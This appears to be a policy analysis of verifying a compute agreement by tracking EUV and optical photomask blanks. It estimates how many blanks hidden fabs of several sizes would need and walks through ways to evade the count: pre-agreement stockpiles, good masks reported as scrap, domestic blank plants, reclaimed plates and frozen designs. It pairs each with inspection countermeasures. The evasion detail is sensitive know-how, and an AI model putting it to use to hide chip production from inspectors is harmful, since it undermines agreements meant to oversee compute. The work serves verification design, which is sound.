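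Secret production at a declared fab would not require a new scanner, a new building or many new staff. Printing the small fab's 1,000 wafers a month with 14 EUV masks would take about 80 hours of scanner time, or 11 percent of one machine's month. A plant with a dozen scanners could easily hide that use, and counting the scanners would not reveal it. The owner would still need a set of masks for the secret chip, and could not legitimately account for them if each EUV blank had to be traced to a declared mask and a declared design.

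The case for tracking mask blanks is weakest for a fab without EUV. The middle fab would use about 495 optical blanks a year, or 0.05 percent of roughly 910,000. The balance error would have to be below 150 blanks, and the records would have to cover many more suppliers and mask shops, many of which make coarse masks for old products and have never had a reason to track each plate. Even if only 1 percent of the entries were wrong, inspectors would have to investigate about 9,000 discrepancies a year, compared with 200 for EUV. Such a fab's optical scanners, staff and building are much better clues than its blanks.

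## Blanks that never appear in shipment figures

Even a complete record of the blanks shipped after an agreement began could miss a clandestine fab. Its owner might have stockpiled blanks beforehand, taken good ones that a declared mask shop had written off as scrap, or made them domestically. The fab might also need hardly any new blanks.

### Stocks bought before the agreement

If a hidden fab starts with a stock of S blanks and uses B a year, inspectors will find none missing for S ÷ B years. A stock of 500 EUV blanks would last:

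Small: 500 ÷ 16 = about 31 years

Middle: 500 ÷ 105 = almost 5 years

Large: 500 ÷ 500 = 1 year

The small fab's figure assumes a new design every year. If it kept its one design, it would need only 16 of the 500 blanks. The middle fab's figure depends on how well its mask shop and designers do. The stock would last 11 years at the low-demand estimates and about 3 years for a competent newcomer, but only 9 months if everything went wrong.

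At $38,000 to $65,000 each, 500 EUV blanks would cost $19 million to $33 million, much less than one EUV scanner. They are 2.5 percent of estimated world shipments for 2026, and a chipmaker of Samsung's size uses that many in about five weeks. A smaller buyer would find it harder to collect them now, because HOYA cannot fully meet its existing orders. Eastmoney points out that a shortage of blanks delays masks for new chips as well as replacements for worn ones, so hoarding would also hurt the buyer. Besides its 500 EUV blanks, the middle fab would need about 1,370 optical blanks, which are easier to buy.

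Storage life depends mainly on whether the blanks are already coated with resist. Advanced masks use chemically amplified resists, in which the electron beam releases a little acid that drives the chemical change. Small amounts of moisture or airborne contamination can upset this reaction. Huang and Kwon (1998) found that moisture broke down some of the acid-releasing compounds in stored films. The resist then needed a different electron dose, or became thinner where the beam had not touched it. Dry storage was the most effective remedy. Qian, Chan and colleagues (2002) examined how suppliers' packaging and storage conditions affect shelf life in *Photomask blank shelf-life study on e-beam chemically amplified resists*, and warned that long delays would make line widths harder to control.

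Coated plates have lasted more than two months in some tests, and at least four months with a protective layer over the resist. These results are about two decades old and come from optical blanks, so current EUV resists may do better or worse. Old resist would not ruin a stockpile if the mask shop had coating equipment, because the owner could buy uncoated blanks or strip the old resist and apply a fresh layer.

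There seems to be no published storage life for EUV blanks without resist, and the nearest evidence is about finished masks. Franke, Frommhold and colleagues at the research institute imec report that during storage a mask's ruthenium film oxidizes and carbon builds up on the surface. Both effects slightly change the width of printed lines, but EUV light reverses them while the first wafers are exposed, and storing the mask in vacuum avoids the contamination. An unpatterned blank should keep at least as well because the absorber still covers the ruthenium, so it would be unwise to assume that a hidden stock expires within a few years.

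Inspectors could require every company to declare its stock on the first day. Any undeclared blank they found later would then be evidence of a hidden stock. To check the declarations, they would have to reconstruct years of sales. If shipments grew steadily from 3,800 EUV blanks in 2019 to 20,000 in 2026, suppliers shipped about 80,000 over those eight years. Even at a mask yield of 90 percent, mask shops would have scrapped 8,000 of them, mostly with no inspector present. A company that had hidden 500 blanks could claim they were among those scrapped, which would be hard to disprove. Suppliers could make such claims easier to check by publishing hashes of their sales records now, and mask shops could do the same with their scrap records.

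### Good plates reported as scrap

Suppose a declared mask shop starts 2,000 EUV masks a year and 90 percent of them are good. It reports a yield of 85 percent:

Scrap reported: 2,000 × 0.15 = 300 plates

Real scrap: 2,000 × 0.10 = 200 plates

The other 100 good masks are undeclared. They can carry the hidden fab's design, which makes them more useful to its owner than stolen unpatterned blanks. If the hidden fab has its own mask shop, the declared shop could instead leave some blanks unused and pass them on to it. The declared shop needs only 1,889 starts to deliver the 1,700 good masks it declares, which leaves 111 blanks.

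The lie needed depends on how many good EUV masks the hidden fab requires:

| | Small fab | Middle fab | Large fab |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good EUV masks needed in a year | 14 | 84 | 350 |
| Yield the declared shop would report | 89.3% | 85.8% | 72.5% |
| Scrapped plates to check at random | 42 | 10 | 5 |

Inspectors could not detect the first two from the reported yield. With 2,000 starts and a true yield of 90 percent, the number of failures varies by about 13 a year by chance, so even someone who knew the true yield could not detect the small fab's 14 masks. That person would notice the middle fab's 84, but no outsider knows a particular shop's true yield. The industry's average EUV yield rose from 74 to 91 percent in one year, and a shop that takes on harder designs can plausibly blame them for a drop. A yield of 72.5 percent would look poor today, though it was normal in 2018.

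Requiring shops to keep every scrapped plate until inspectors have seen it would largely close this gap. The shop in the example would have to show inspectors 300 plates but would have only 200. Inspectors who asked to see 9 of the 300, chosen at random, would have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one missing. The last row of the table gives the same calculation for each fab. The plates would be easy to store, since 300 weigh about 100 kg.

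The shop might present cheap substitutes, so inspectors would need to read serial numbers and compare some plates with the original flaw maps. It might also lend masks to the hidden fab and later present them as scrap. To prevent this, inspectors should see each plate within a few weeks of its recorded failure. The shop should keep the pieces of any broken plate.

Customers may object to the rule because a scrapped mask still carries their design. The shop could cover the pattern during the check, then crush the plate in front of the inspectors. The same procedure would have to apply to masks that fabs retire and to plates used for tuning machines, which could be another 100 to 200 a year at a shop of this size. Otherwise a dishonest shop could claim that missing plates were retired or used for tuning rather than scrapped.

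### Blanks made at home

A government with its own undeclared blank plant would not need to divert shipped blanks. Shipments would match known use exactly, however many blanks the hidden fab used.

A plant that makes EUV blanks is hard to build. AGC lists the steps as making the glass, polishing, wet cleaning, film deposition, resist coating and measurement. Even the glass is specialized, because ordinary quartz glass expands by about half a millionth of its length per degree Celsius. A pattern 100 mm long would grow by 5 nm if it warmed by a tenth of a degree. The printed image would grow by a quarter of that, 1.25 nm, which matters on a leading-edge layer. Blank makers therefore use titanium-doped glass, which expands far less.

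The maker next adds the mirror by ion-beam deposition. A beam of charged atoms knocks material off a block of molybdenum or silicon, and the loosened atoms settle on the plate. The machine has to do this 80 to 100 times, alternating between the two materials. If every pair of films came out 1 percent too thick, the mirror would reflect best at about 13.6 nm instead of 13.5. The chamber must also shed almost no particles. To find flaws that disturb only the mirror, the maker needs an inspection tool that uses EUV light.

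Companies with long experience in glass and coatings took many years to learn all this. AGC began research in 2003 and started production in 2017 (AGC, 2020). In 2020 it was aiming for half of the world market by 2025, but industry estimates now put its share at 20 to 25 percent. HOYA does not seem to have published a comparable starting date.

S&S Tech, the Korean entrant, began its EUV work in 2017, having made optical blanks since the 2000s. It says it settled the structure of its EUV blank between 2020 and 2022 and spent 2023 and 2024 controlling defects. It built its EUV plant in Yongin between July 2021 and October 2025, according to The Asia Business Daily's *S&S Tech Completes "Yongin EUV-dedicated Center"*. Tsai and Kuo reported in *Samsung will adopt South Korea-made mask blanks to EUV process* that Samsung might start using the blanks as early as the second quarter of 2026. In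 November, nine years after S&S Tech began its EUV work, Samsung was still evaluating them.

A hidden fab could accept lower standards than Samsung's. If it had a captive supplier, it could use the worst blanks for contact layers, where the absorber covers most flaws, and accept a low yield on the rest. If only a quarter of its masks were good, the middle fab would use 336 EUV blanks a year, or six to seven a week. A plant still years away from satisfying Samsung might be able to make that many. The long timelines are therefore a better guide to when a country could sell EUV blanks than to when it could supply one secret fab.

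Inspectors could not find such a plant by counting blanks, so they would have to look for the plant itself. Sales of ion-beam deposition machines and EUV inspection tools are probably the best lead, because few companies make them. Orders for low-expansion glass could also help. AGC calls itself the only supplier with every step in-house, which suggests that other makers buy some of their materials. The building is less conspicuous than a fab. S&S Tech's Yongin plant, which also makes pellicles, has 3,630 square meters of clean room, and The Asia Business Daily puts the company's investment at about 100 billion won ($71 million).

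If a country declared its blank plant, inspectors could treat it like any other supplier and compare the glass it received with the blanks it shipped and the plates it rejected. Inspectors would also have to keep the rejected plates, since some might still be good enough for a hidden fab.

### Chinese production in 2025 and 2026

China is the most important case because it has advanced fabs and cannot freely buy EUV equipment. There seems to be no public evidence that any Chinese company makes EUV blanks in volume. The Chinese financial site CFi reported in September 2026 that EUV blanks were under embargo and that China made almost none of its own blanks for 193 nm light. It said Japanese makers held 83 percent of the world market for 193 nm blanks.

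The supply of optical blanks is changing faster because a Chinese company bought a foreign producer. In September 2025, Fusion New Material, which mainly makes conductive paste for solar cells, agreed to buy the blank business of South Korea's SK Enpulse for 68 billion won ($49 million). The business was in mass production but had revenue of only 4.3 million yuan (about $600,000) the year before and a larger operating loss, according to *China’s Fusion New Material Gains on Plan to Buy Chip Raw Material* (Tang, 2025). Fusion completed the purchase in March 2026 for 298 million yuan, less than the agreed price, according to *Aggregate Materials* (GMT8 Press, 2026).

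The buyer, Fusion (聚和材料), makes integrating the Korean business a priority for the year in its annual meeting papers, *2025 年年度股东会会议资料* (2026), and describes it as a quick way into lithography materials. Fusion plans a factory in Shanghai and has ordered the first equipment. Its plans cover blanks for 193 and 248 nm light, not EUV.

In June 2026, the company said that SK hynix and several mask shops, including Chinese ones, had qualified its blanks and were buying them, according to 钛媒体's *聚和材料：空白掩膜版产品已通过SK海力士等国内外半导体客户的量产验证*. New Chinese customers will test the Korean-made plates for at least six months and switch to Chinese-made ones once the domestic factory opens. Large-scale production in China has therefore yet to begin, but the buyer acquired a working process instead of spending a decade developing one. That is a reason not to rely too much on the timelines of AGC and S&S Tech, at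 least for optical blanks.

These blanks would be enough for a fab without EUV. In a 2023 survey, mask experts' answers for the most advanced chips made without EUV ranged from the 14 nm generation to just above 5 nm, according to Semiconductor Engineering's *Industry Luminaries Highlight Opportunities For Advancing The Non-EUV Leading Edge*. Christopher Progler of Photronics said some of his customers wanted to use 193 nm light for individual layers even below 7 nm. China has also begun producing its own immersion scanners, the optical machines such a fab would use, according to *China starts production of home grown immersion DUV chipmaking tools*, a Reuters article in The Standard. The article adds that China has a prototype EUV scanner but remains years from producing chips with it.

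The optical-only version of the middle fab would use about 495 blanks a year, or two per working day. A domestic optical plant could supply these without any crossing a border, so inspectors might notice only if they could count the plant's output. If China's EUV prototype leads to a production machine, its makers will need EUV masks to test it, so research on EUV blanks is probably under way.

### Reclaimed plates

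A fab can also buy fewer blanks by reusing plates. Plates that fail before etching are the easiest to recover, because the mask shop only has to strip the resist and apply a new coat. A finished optical mask takes more work, because the shop has to remove the old film, clean or polish the glass and deposit a new film. The reclaimed plate may be good enough for the coarse layers, which make up much of a mask set.

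Finished EUV masks are harder to reclaim. Etching removes only absorber and leaves the mirror underneath intact, so a skilled shop could in principle strip the remaining absorber and deposit a new layer. But the thin ruthenium film over the mirror might not survive the process, and replacing the mirror too would take most of the equipment in a blank plant. There seems to be no public count of how many plates of either type mask shops reclaim.

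At most, a fab could reuse every failed plate, every test mask and every mask that a respin replaced. It would then have to buy only the plates still in use or kept as spares at the end of the year. The middle fab would need 28 EUV masks for its two products and 28 spares, or 56 plates instead of 105. The small fab would need 14 instead of 16, and the large fab 150 instead of 500. Actual savings would be lower, since many plates would become free too late in the year to be reused.

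Under the same detection rule as before, the balance error for EUV blanks would have to be below these limits:

| | Small fab | Middle fab | Large fab |
|---|---|---|---|
| No plates reclaimed | 5 | 32 | 152 |
| Every possible plate reclaimed | 4 | 17 | 46 |

A hidden fab could also obtain old plates from declared fabs. Samsung's blanks for 2026 would make about 5,000 EUV masks, so diverting 2 percent of them at retirement would yield 100 plates. Inspectors should therefore track each mask until they have seen it destroyed. Retired masks could be even more useful if the hidden fab did not erase them. If it had a complete set for an AI processor and a process close enough to the original, it could start printing chips without any blanks.

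### A design that never changes

A fab that stops designing almost stops buying blanks, as the small fab does after its first year.

The larger fabs could do the same for a while. If the middle fab finished its development work and divided its 60,000 wafers a year equally between its two products, each mask would print 30,000 a year. At Chen's estimate of 200,000 wafers per EUV mask, the first copies would last more than six years, and the spares would double that. The large fab, with four products, would print 60,000 wafers a year with each mask, so it would need spares or replacements after a little over three years.

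Commercial chipmakers rarely freeze a design for long, because competitors would overtake them. A secret program faces less competitive pressure, especially if the agreement also slows everyone else's chip development.

Inspecting blanks can't narrow this gap in later years, because the fab is no longer using any. Inspectors have to catch the first purchase, so they should have the account working from the day the agreement begins. They should also never write off an unexplained loss merely because the following years balance, since a fab that bought 16 EUV blanks in year one and none afterwards would produce the same record.

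### Which gaps defeat the count

False scrap reports and reclaimed plates make it harder, but not impossible, to detect a clandestine fab by accounting for mask blanks. If mask shops keep their scrap for inspection, inspectors can use serial numbers to identify plates that were reported as scrapped but are missing. Mid-sized and large fabs that reclaimed plates would still have to hide some blank purchases, though inspectors would need about two to three times the accuracy to detect them.

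A government that can make its own blanks can keep them out of shipment figures entirely, which will probably happen with optical blanks well before EUV ones. Stockpiling blanks in advance hides a fab's demand only until the stock runs out. A stock of 500 EUV blanks would last the large fab a year and the middle one about five, or longer if the fab also froze its designs.

If the small fab never changed its design, its owner could buy all the EUV blanks it needed before the agreement began: 16 blanks, for about $1 million or less. No later count of shipments, however accurate, would then reveal the fab.
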